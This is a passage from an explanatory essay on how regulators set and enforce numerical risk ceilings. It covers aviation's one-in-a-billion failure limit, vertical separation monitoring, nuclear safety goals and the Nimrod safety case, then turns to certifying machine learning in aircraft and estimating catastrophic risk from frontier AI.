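The evidence for fail-safe design is better. Suppose an engine shuts down in flight once every 200,000 hours. With two engines per airplane, the jet fleet would have had nearly 800 shutdowns in 2025. At most two fatal accidents that year, at Louisville and Ahmedabad, involved the loss of an engine or its thrust. Backups evidently cover nearly all such failures. Downer's explanation also depends on backups, because they let engineers learn from a failure without a crash.

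The case for the calculated number is much weaker. The 10⁻⁹ guideline has stayed the same since the 1980s, yet the fatal accident rate for 2016–2025 was 60 percent lower than in the previous decade. System failures don't seem to have declined faster than other causes either. In the 1960s, regulators guessed that system failures caused a tenth of severe accidents. In the latest decade they caused five, about a sixth of the total. The calculation may still be valuable because it makes engineers look for single failures and missing inspections, even if its result is a poor forecast.

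Better data on less severe conditions could show how accurate manufacturers' forecasts are, because manufacturers predict rates for these too and they happen often enough to check. A hazardous condition predicted at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, for example, should occur about ten times in 100 million flight hours. If analysis explains most of the safety record, these predictions should be about as accurate for new systems as for inherited ones, whereas if Downer is right, they should be much less accurate for new systems. The 787's batteries fit his view, since they failed at about a hundred times the predicted rate. But they are famous because they failed, and nobody has published a comparison that includes the new systems that worked.

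Electric air taxis could provide another test. EASA applies the 10⁻⁹ limit to those that carry paying passengers or fly over cities, and manufacturers assess them with much the same methods they use for airliners, but the designs have little service history. A fleet would need to fly about three million hours without a catastrophic system failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its combined rate of such failures is below 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. That rate is still ten times the target British regulators set for Concorde.

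## Can a numerical ceiling be enforced without prescribed methods?

If nobody can observe whether an airplane meets a risk ceiling, the authority can only check whether the manufacturer used methods the authority accepts. A catastrophic failure condition at the 10⁻⁹ limit would almost certainly not occur during certification, and neither would one a hundred times more likely, so the FAA can't tell the two apart by watching test flights. It can see whether the manufacturer looked for single failures, justified its failure rates and checked its backups for shared causes.

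The authority doesn't have to dictate one method. The FAA describes its circular as "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance, and it considers alternatives, though it advises manufacturers to get its agreement early. Following the circular doesn't guarantee approval either. If the FAA learns of circumstances in which the circular's methods wouldn't produce a compliant design, it can demand more evidence. So a manufacturer may choose its method, but the FAA can't enforce the number until it has accepted a method.

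The number still affects the design. On the invented airliner, it was the reason for installing three elevator channels instead of two.

### Hazards without a probability limit

The FAA replaces the probability limit with a design requirement for some hazards, mostly where it sees no credible way to calculate the probability.

A single brake failure must not more than double the stopping distance. The FAA considers this safe enough without further analysis. It adds that such failures can happen in circumstances too varied for anyone to work out their outcome or frequency in a structured way. The same failure might be harmless on a long, dry runway and deadly on a short, wet one. The exception is narrow, and the probability rule applies again if a broken brake line also stops the ground spoilers from working.

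Escape slides and emergency lights are exempt for a similar reason. So many things can lead to an evacuation that the FAA has not been able to define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show compliance. It requires particular features and demonstrations instead. For example, a slide must deploy and inflate five times in a row at each exit. This is very weak statistical evidence, since five successes show with 95 percent confidence only that the slide fails less than 45 percent of the time. The test is still useful because it exposes gross defects.

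The circular doesn't explain why it exempts engine rotor bursts. A likely reason is that manufacturers could not meet the single-failure ban, because one broken disk can throw heavy fragments through the airplane and no practical shield stops all of them. Manufacturers must instead take every practical precaution, such as routing hydraulic lines away from the likely paths of debris. Under separate FAA guidance, they are also expected to show that if a third of a disk breaks loose, the chance of a catastrophe is no more than 1 in 20. Engineers can calculate this chance from the airplane's geometry, without knowing how often disks break.

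In each case the FAA chose a requirement it could check over a probability that somebody would have had to guess. The drawback is that these hazards don't count against the one-in-a-billion limit, even though a rotor burst killed 111 people on United Flight 232.

### Nobody adds up the total

Section 25.1309 limits the probability of each catastrophic failure condition separately and sets no limit for the airplane as a whole. The original British target of 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together assumed about a hundred such conditions, but nobody has to count them or add up their probabilities.

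Until November 2024, the UK's armed forces did have a limit on the total. A 2011 regulation capped the combined probability of losing an aircraft through a technical fault at one in a million per flying hour, and applied the same limit to technical failures that killed somebody. The Military Aviation Authority then replaced this with a limit for each failure condition. Its *Transitional Arrangements for RA 1230* (2024) gives several reasons. People had found the old regulation difficult to comply with, and its wording left them unsure whether the limit covered lost aircraft, deaths or both. Counting deaths also brought in equipment such as lifejackets, which can save the crew after a crash but do nothing to prevent one. The systems on a modern aircraft are also no longer independent of each other.

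That last reason is weak. The sum of several events' probabilities is never less than the chance that at least one of them happens, even if the events are not independent. Shared causes can make the figure for an individual condition much too low, as they did for the elevator channels, but the new regulation relies on those figures too.

The Military Aviation Authority's new text, *Design Safety Targets*, says that for a design already certified to civil standards, nobody has to "reverse back through the complete design" to prove how each condition contributes to the total. It calls setting these limits a "one-way process". The authority divides an acceptable total into budgets for the designers, but nobody adds the results back up. For several classes of military aircraft, the budget is 10⁻⁸ per condition. A hundred conditions at that limit add up to the old total of 10⁻⁶, and more would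 exceed it.

The regulator admits that a hundred may be too few for a complex aircraft and too many for a simple drone, so it wants the assumption validated for each design. For larger certified drones, the more lenient limit is based on no more than ten catastrophic conditions, and more complex drones are expected to meet a stricter limit. This is a sensible compromise, because counting conditions is much easier than calculating a reliable total, and it detects the most obvious way the total could grow. Section 25.1309 has no such check. The accident record tests the civil total, but only after accidents have happened and only for all airplane types combined.

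### How better engines bought longer flights

A numerical ceiling lets a designer offset extra risk in one place with an improvement in another. Separate safeguards prevent this, because each is required however good the others are. The rules for twin-engine flights over oceans combine the two approaches.

For decades, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at one-engine speed. The limit dated from the time of piston engines, which failed often. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and the FAA began approving diversions of up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA's 2007 rule on extended operations links the permitted diversion time to how often the airliner's type of engine shuts down in flight across the world fleet.

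| Permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Independent loss of both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Over 180 minutes (330 in this example) | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last column is a simplified calculation and not part of the rule. It assumes that either engine stops first and that the other then fails independently during the diversion:

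2 × (shutdown rate per hour)² × diversion time in hours

Because the shutdown rate is squared, a modest improvement in the engines could allow much longer diversions. If the FAA had held the probability at 10⁻⁸, cutting the rate from 0.05 to 0.02 would have justified a diversion of 12.5 hours. The FAA allowed three hours, which gave airlines more direct routes while using most of the improvement to increase safety.

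This is a good argument for allowing some trading. A fixed 60-minute limit would still have been based on the failure rates of engines that airlines no longer used. But the calculation holds only if the engines fail independently. In January 2008, ice restricted the fuel flow to both engines of a British Airways 777 as it approached Heathrow. The plane landed short of the runway, and everyone survived. A lower rate of ordinary engine failures would not have prevented the accident.

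The FAA therefore requires some safeguards however reliable the engines are. One is the restriction, described earlier, on doing the same maintenance work on both engines during one visit. Another is that the diversion must end at least 15 minutes before the most time-limited system runs out, which may be the cargo hold's fire suppression. Section 25.1309 also combines a numerical limit with a fixed rule, so more frequent inspections can offset a less reliable pump but not a breach of the single-failure ban.

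### Vertical separation: a limit checked partly by measurement

Another aviation limit, almost as strict as 10⁻⁹, comes much closer to being measured. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, airliners fly at levels 1,000 feet apart, half the earlier spacing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, limits the resulting collision risk to 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour and allows no more than half of this to come from technical errors in keeping height.

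Counting collisions would take too long. At the traffic level of May 2025, the Middle East would need more than 200 years without a collision to show that it met the limit. Regional agencies instead measure more frequent events and put them into a collision model.

Part of the risk comes from faulty equipment. An altimeter may show the assigned height when the airplane is hundreds of feet higher or lower. This failure is latent because the controllers' screens show the altimeter's reading, so neither they nor the pilots can see the error. Monitoring systems can find it by measuring the airplane's height independently. According to ICAO, operators must have their fleets monitored at least every two years or 1,000 flight hours. Between 2016 and 2026, the agency for the Pacific and North America identified 278 aircraft with large errors.

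MIDRMA's *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026), from the Middle East's monitoring agency, shows how the model uses these measurements. An airplane in the region passes another at the next level about once every eight flight hours. The report estimates the probability that equipment errors have closed the 1,000-foot gap between two such airplanes at 1.86 × 10⁻⁹. The model multiplies these figures and adjusts for the airplanes' size and speed and for how often they are also on the same track. The result is 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, about one twenty-eighth of the technical limit.

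This is still partly a calculation. Nobody has observed enough passes to count events that rare, so analysts extrapolate from the much smaller height errors that monitoring finds. But those errors are real measurements, and simple geometry links a height error to a collision, whereas a certified airliner can fail in many more ways.

The rest of the risk comes from mistakes by pilots and controllers, which the agencies estimate from reports of airplanes at the wrong level. The FAA's safety assessments include no probability for human error, but here there are events to count. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting of the Regional Airspace Safety Monitoring Advisory* (2026) gives the results for Asia and the Pacific in 2025, including these:

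| Airspace | Flight hours | Reported deviations | Reports per 100,000 hours | Estimated total risk per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 1,956,000 | 74 | 3.8 | 8.05 × 10⁻⁹ (over the limit) |
| Australia and neighbors | 1,355,000 | 123 | 9.1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Southeast Asia | 5,638,000 | 63 | 1.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| North Korea | 319 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Pacific had exceeded the limit in 2024 too, when PARMO, the agency that monitors it, recorded 880.5 minutes of flight at incorrect levels. Airlines kept flying there with the reduced spacing. After one airplane's deviation lasted 64 minutes, the authorities changed the air traffic control software and gave controllers refresher training, and they plan to introduce a new control system in Honolulu in 2027. On the busy routes between Hawaii and the North American mainland, the estimated risk fell by 57 percent in a year but was still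 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. In practice, exceeding the limit leads to corrective measures but does not stop the traffic.

The weakness of this system is that fewer reports produce a lower risk estimate. North Korea officially meets the limit with a risk of zero, based on 319 flight hours and an email saying that nothing had happened. In the Middle East, MIDRMA received only three reports of pilot errors, controller errors or collision-avoidance alerts in 2025. It called this unacceptable, but still recorded the overall limit as "achieved", with a risk of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If May's traffic was typical of the year, the three reports are about 0.12 per 100,000 flight hours. Australia and its neighbors had 4.5 per 100,000 for pilot errors alone, almost 40 times the rate. Middle Eastern crews are very unlikely to be that much better, so missing reports probably explain most of the difference.

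The Pacific's high figure may therefore partly reflect more honest reporting. An authority that punished regions for exceeding the limit would give them a reason to report less.

### US nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. Americans' risk of dying in other accidents was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal worked out to 5 in 10 million a year. In a community of 10,000 people, that is one death in 200 years. A second goal applies the same 0.1 percent to deaths from cancer.

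Nobody can check such figures by counting deaths. NRC staff use targets for reactor accidents instead: damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000. Engineers estimate these frequencies with fault trees much like those used for airplanes. At the target rate, the roughly 95 US reactors together would damage a core only about once a century, so operating experience is still too short to confirm the estimates, though it can cast doubt on them. Downer cites worldwide estimates of one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, which is about three to eight times as frequent as the core-damage target allows, but these estimates include designs that the NRC never licensed.

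The NRC uses its numerical goals to judge whether its own rules are strict enough, not as a condition for licensing individual plants. The reactors now operating got their licenses mostly by meeting prescribed design requirements, such as the requirement that safety systems still work after any single failure.

Since 1998, the NRC has also let plant operators use risk calculations to justify license changes. It generally accepts a change that raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year. It considers increases up to ten times larger only if the plant's total frequency stays below one in 10,000 per year. These larger increases therefore require someone to add up the total, which nobody has to do in aviation. The operator must also keep several independent layers of protection, whatever the calculation shows.

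### The Nimrod safety case

Whoever writes a safety case has more freedom than under any of these systems. They must argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but they can largely choose the argument. The British military relied on safety cases for its aircraft, and its airworthiness regulations also contained the one-in-a-million limit that the 2011 regulation later adopted.

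On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier, and the aircraft's safety case, completed shortly before the accident, should have revealed it. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, told nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the document left 40 percent of the risks open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case didn't address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and very hot pipes were close together.

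The Ministry of Defence had paid the Nimrod's manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write its safety case. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft took part, and few of them knew that the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases started from the assumption that an aircraft was safe, and that auditors checked the process rather than the substance. He calls the result "paper safety". An earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had also heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

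The Nimrod's safety case shows a problem with checking methods instead of checking the number. It had the expected form, so a reviewer who looked only for the required steps could have approved it. The defect was obvious only to someone who looked at the aircraft or asked why so many risks were still open.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the services write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority, which the government set up after his review, still uses safety cases, and its manual has a chapter on their common pitfalls.

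### When each kind of enforcement works

Depending on what people know about the hazard, an authority can enforce a ceiling by measurement, by calculation or only by prescribing methods, and each approach can be gamed.

| How the authority checks | What it needs | How people can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The harm, or an event that leads to it in a known way, happens often enough to count | Report fewer events, or leave out places with poor data |
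| Calculation | The parts have known failure rates, and engineers can list how they fail together and check their independence | Split one failure condition into several, rate it as less severe, choose a favorable confidence level, or leave out a cause |
| Method only | Experience shows which practices prevent the harm | Produce the required documents without looking for the hazards |

Most systems combine these three approaches. On a single airliner, the pumps have a calculated failure rate, the software has an assurance level instead, and the escape slides must pass a fixed test. Checks against the collision limit use direct measurement for altimeters, but for human error they rely on reports that countries must submit and sometimes don't. An authority that wanted to set a ceiling on the risk from a frontier AI model would have to decide which of the three it could use.

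The people who gain from a favorable result usually supply the evidence for it, so the best protection is evidence they don't control. Altimeter monitoring is hard to manipulate because equipment outside the airplane measures the airplane's height. MIDRMA is now moving to a system that uses the position signals airplanes broadcast on ordinary flights, and proposes to require at least five valid readings for each aircraft within 90 days. MIDRMA has no comparable way to detect controllers' unreported mistakes.

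## How is machine learning being certified for use in aircraft?

European regulators and the industry's standards committee are preparing to accept machine learning in aircraft, at first only where a failure would be no worse than "major", two classes below "catastrophic". As of December 2026, most of their documents are still drafts. They have in mind neural networks, which are large formulas with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers supply examples rather than writing the decision rules themselves, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the examples closely enough.

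### Why software assurance doesn't fit

Reviewers cannot trace a learned function back to a requirement as they can with ordinary code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe learned functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

For example, the developer of a network that spots No Entry signs beside a taxiway can require it to detect every such sign within 85 meters, but can't write down what a sign looks like in rain, at dusk or half hidden behind a truck. The training images supply that detail instead. If none of them shows snow, the network in effect lacks a requirement about snow, and nobody will discover this by reading the code.

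Code coverage is also nearly useless for neural networks. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds stored numbers (the weights) in a loop, so processing a single image executes almost all of the code. The same program would get the same coverage score with weights trained to recognize cats.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets out an approach called "learning assurance". Developers still write requirements for the whole system, but below that level they have to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, that the network performs well enough on data it was not trained on, and that it works in all foreseeable conditions. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a few learned systems, including one that classifies runway signs, have proved compatible with conventional assurance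 up to level C, the level for major failures. Above level C, the standard verification methods are insufficient.

### The rules in December 2026

| Document | Stage | Types of learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Supervised (from labeled examples), some unsupervised (from unlabeled data) |
| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published on November 10, 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised |
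| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published on June 3, 2026; comments closed on August 12 | Adds reinforcement learning (by trial and error) |
| Industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due for publication on December 31, 2026 | Supervised only |

Under the concept paper, EASA will initially accept no learned component that includes level A or B software or hardware, because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels don't exist yet. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes develop two independent items to a lower level than the function they jointly support, because each backs up the other. EASA doesn't allow this inside a learned component.

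On the invented airliner, then, a network couldn't replace the level A program in the elevator channels, even with three differently trained copies.

EASA also sorts AI systems separately by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act while a person oversees them, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is supposed to apply those standards to particular parts of aviation. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan,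 2026). The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA says is the last in its current plan, extends the guidance to Level 3.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, has been working on the standard ARP6983/ED-324 since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, sets level C as the highest level allowed for aircraft. If the functional hazard assessment calls for a higher level, a manufacturer can't use the standard. For air traffic control software, which has its own scale, the draft allows one level higher than EASA's concept paper does.

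The first SAE ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists December 31. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

The draft standard also excludes systems that keep learning in service. If the weights changed after certification, the test results would no longer apply to the network in use. Freezing the weights prevents this, but the system's surroundings can still change. If an airport put up signs of a new design, for example, the network would miss more of them. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking every applicant how they will detect this kind of drift once a system is in use.

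In the United States, the FAA has issued initial guidance and discussed its roadmap for AI safety assurance with industry at a meeting in November 2024. The committee presented its draft standard at another FAA meeting in August 2025. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on US research from 2021 to 2024, still found, for AI and machine learning, "uncertainty around how to employ them and certify them confidently".

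The first European approvals are likely to be modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

A recurring difficulty in the draft standard is that it treats a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also defines safety in machine learning as performance that reaches a threshold, with some errors accepted. A network is therefore "correct" if it is right often enough, and someone has to determine how often that is.

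### From errors per image to failures per hour

Suppose a network processes ten images a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. In an hour it processes 36,000 images and makes 36 errors on average. Those errors could be spread out, each lasting a tenth of a second, and a simple filter would remove them. They could also occur in a row, so that the network fails to detect something directly ahead for 3.6 seconds. The error rate is the same in both cases, but only the second is dangerous.

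*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a full example. A camera on a taxiing airplane sends images to a neural network that detects No Entry signs, and the system alerts the pilots if they are about to enter a prohibited area. Losing the alert is classed as a minor failure because the pilots also watch for signs, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes and allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An average flight passes two such signs, so the network and its filter may miss a given sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴.

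Engineers don't normally put software errors into fault trees, but Pai includes the network's mistakes alongside hardware failures and expects regulators to require something similar.

The system has time to examine 12 images of each sign, and it confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai sets the permitted miss rate at 0.1 per image. If the misses are independent, the chance of failure is the sum, for m from 7 to 12, of

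C(12, m) × 0.1ᵐ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵐ

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. A network that misses one image in ten thus appears to miss only one sign in 20,000.

The misses aren't independent, as Pai acknowledges. The airplane taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilots need three seconds to react, and the brakes need about 20 meters. That leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for all 12 images, so each is nearly the same as the one before. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, so if low sun hides the sign in the first image, it probably hides it in the twelfth. The table shows how much this dependence could matter. The middle row is an invented case, and every row has an average miss rate of 0.1 per image.

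| How the misses are distributed | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across images | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | One quarter |
| 1% of signs are hard, and the network misses them in 90% of images | 10⁻² | 50 times |
| All 12 images of a sign are identical | 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

Hard inputs cause the same trouble here as they did for separately written programs.

Pai replies that the formula is for choosing requirements, and that developers must verify them with realistic, correlated images. Pai also argues that the requirements remain valid, since random behavior lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. That argument doesn't justify the limit of 0.1 per image, because the network in the middle row meets it and still misses signs 50 times too often. The safety of the design depends on Pai's other requirement, the one for whole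 signs.

That requirement can be tested, but only because the failure is minor and the limit is therefore loose. By the rule of three, 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of a miss is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. An airline could collect that many approaches.

Pai also calculates how many test images a developer needs in order to trust the measured error rate:

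number of images ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable gap between the error rate in the test and the true one, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε at 0.012 and δ at 1 in 1,000, the formula requires 26,393 images. That number is inversely proportional to the square of ε, so an ε of 10⁻⁵ would require 38 billion. Pai describes the formula as pessimistic, and about 300,000 images could be enough to show an error rate below 10⁻⁵ if the network made no errors on them. In both cases the images have to be independent, so 12 pictures of one sign count for little more than one.

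The example is also simpler than a real taxiway. It assumes a perfect camera and no objects that resemble the sign, and it leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Limiting what the network can cause

A manufacturer can avoid much of this by making sure that a wrong answer does little harm. EASA's concept paper allows this approach because nobody may be able to explain a network fully and some risk will remain. In Pai's example, the pilots provide the protection. The same system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves out that function, which would need its own hazard assessment. The 737 MAX is a reason to be careful about relying on pilots in this way.

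A conventional program could also check the network's output and overrule it. This works if the program can recognize a dangerous answer without solving the network's whole problem. A monitor for the sign detector might itself need to find signs in the images, which would be as hard for it as for the network. The monitor might instead use a map of the airport's signs, as long as somebody kept the map up to date.

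Collision avoidance is much better suited to such a check. ACAS X, a new family of systems intended to replace the one airliners now carry, chooses its advice from a table. For each combination of distance, direction, speed and other inputs, the table gives every possible instruction a score, and the system picks the one with the highest score. The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being cut down about 180-fold, the horizontal part exceeds two gigabytes, and a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table in compressed form.

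The networks make mistakes, and a wrong instruction could steer an airplane toward the other aircraft. One response is to prove mathematically that certain mistakes can't happen. Christensen and colleagues describe how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten safety properties of early ACAS X networks. One such property might be that the network never advises a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left. A proof covers every input in the stated range, including those nobody would have thought to test.

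Large networks are hard to verify. Many networks are built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Because each unit has these two states, a network with 250 units has up to 2²⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁷⁵. Reluplex can rule out many of these at once, but the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Later tools handle larger networks by accepting approximations. In a comparison of several verification methods for collision avoidance, none was both complete and scalable. Proving ten properties also leaves most of the network's behavior unproved.

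Christensen and colleagues use a different method, called a Safety Net. They run the network on every entry in the table, compare its advice with the correct advice, and copy the entries it gets wrong into a second, smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The combination agrees with the original table at every entry, however bad the network is, but a worse network needs a larger second table.

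They tested this on simplified, open-source versions of the system. The best networks had three to five layers of about 50 to 100 units each and got at least 97 percent of the table's entries right. An error rate of up to 3 percent would be unacceptable for a network working alone, but storing the exceptions reduces the error rate on the table to zero. Together, the networks and stored exceptions were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice, and they fit in existing aircraft computers.

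The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft are usually between them. An earlier study of the same idea dealt with this by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes and using Reluplex and similar tools to check the network throughout each box. To keep that manageable, it fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value for the time until their closest approach. The real ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, so it is not yet known whether a complete system would fit. A mistake in the original table would also pass through to the pilots, just as the rule about landing gear did at Warsaw.

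EASA's current limit would apply even to a perfect copy of the table if the authority rated the function at level A or B. The case for an exception would be strong, because the developer can check every answer and doesn't need to estimate an error rate.

That argument would work for few other uses of machine learning, because it requires a correct answer for every input and few enough inputs to check them all. Collision avoidance meets both conditions because engineers had already solved the problem, and the neural network only made their solution smaller. By contrast, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and nobody has a table of the right answers for them. Yet according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, aviation is turning to machine learning for problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve, including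 seeing in poor visibility.

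## Can the risk from a frontier AI system be estimated well enough to set a ceiling?

Estimates of the chance that a frontier AI system will cause a catastrophe are not yet accurate enough to hold its developer to a numerical limit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers can measure how often a model makes a particular kind of mistake, and they can sometimes forecast mistakes too rare to appear in a small test. But to estimate how likely a mistake is to lead to mass deaths, they need experts' estimates. Even for ransomware, a common crime, two sets of estimates of how much AI raises the risk differed more than tenfold.

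### Proposals that cite aviation's limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the FAA's 10⁻⁹ as an example of a risk threshold, its term for a risk ceiling. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might decide to add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Testers can check for that ability, but they can't tell from it alone how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get the model, and how well society defends itself.

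Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in a limit on risk. It concerns the harm people actually care about, and it puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale. A company that commits to a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Regulators don't have to prescribe safety measures that may soon be out of date.

Koessler and colleagues' main argument against such limits is that the estimates are unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Somebody also has to choose the number, and existing regulators disagree widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging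 from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year.

They therefore recommended that risk thresholds inform companies' decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not determine either. The US nuclear regulator uses its safety goals in roughly the same way. *Certified Safe* (2024) went further and proposed licensing frontier models through a process based on the FAA's type certification. It lists the lack of reliable experiments for showing that a model meets each requirement as one of five major challenges.

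Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats the aviation figure and finds much the same obstacles. Data on rare, severe harms are sparse or absent, and a precise-looking number can make an estimate seem more certain than it is. Companies often leave out safety margins and seldom assess their risks in combination. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because the company never stated one explicitly in it.

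Many companies measure only the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that this can gradually normalize intolerable risks when companies compare a new model with earlier AI models. If each of eight successive models were 10 percent riskier than the last, every release might look acceptable, but the total risk would have more than doubled.

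*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for outside assessors to estimate each company's risk and for the government to cap it. In the group's illustrative scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Both figures are judgments, and they cover a whole period of rapid AI progress, so they can't be compared directly with aviation's limit per flight hour. The cap would limit risk only to the extent that the assessors' estimates were accurate.

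The form of the limit also matters. Safety engineers often measure risk by multiplying a harm's probability by its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, in which case even a negligible probability would exceed any limit on the product. Aviation avoids this by sorting harms into severity classes and limiting only the probability of each class. An AI rule could do the same, but somebody would still have to estimate the probability.

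### Multiplying experts' estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the most detailed attempts so far. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, each with the same formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several steps that must all work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success once the one before has worked. The attack then succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60 percent, the attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time, or about 2.5 times as often. An expert who mistakenly estimated 60 percent instead of 50 at every step would overstate the risk by the same factor.

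Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method, the links between capabilities and harm are too complex for anyone to calculate this change directly, so experts have to estimate it. The experts each give a best guess and a range, discuss their disagreements, and then estimate again. A computer draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk.

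The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts agreed closely about probabilities, differing by less than 6 percent on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times higher. One human expert was also inconsistent, giving a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline.

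In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk. It appeared to reduce the risk in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could pinpoint where they disagree, which a verbal rating such as "high risk" doesn't allow.

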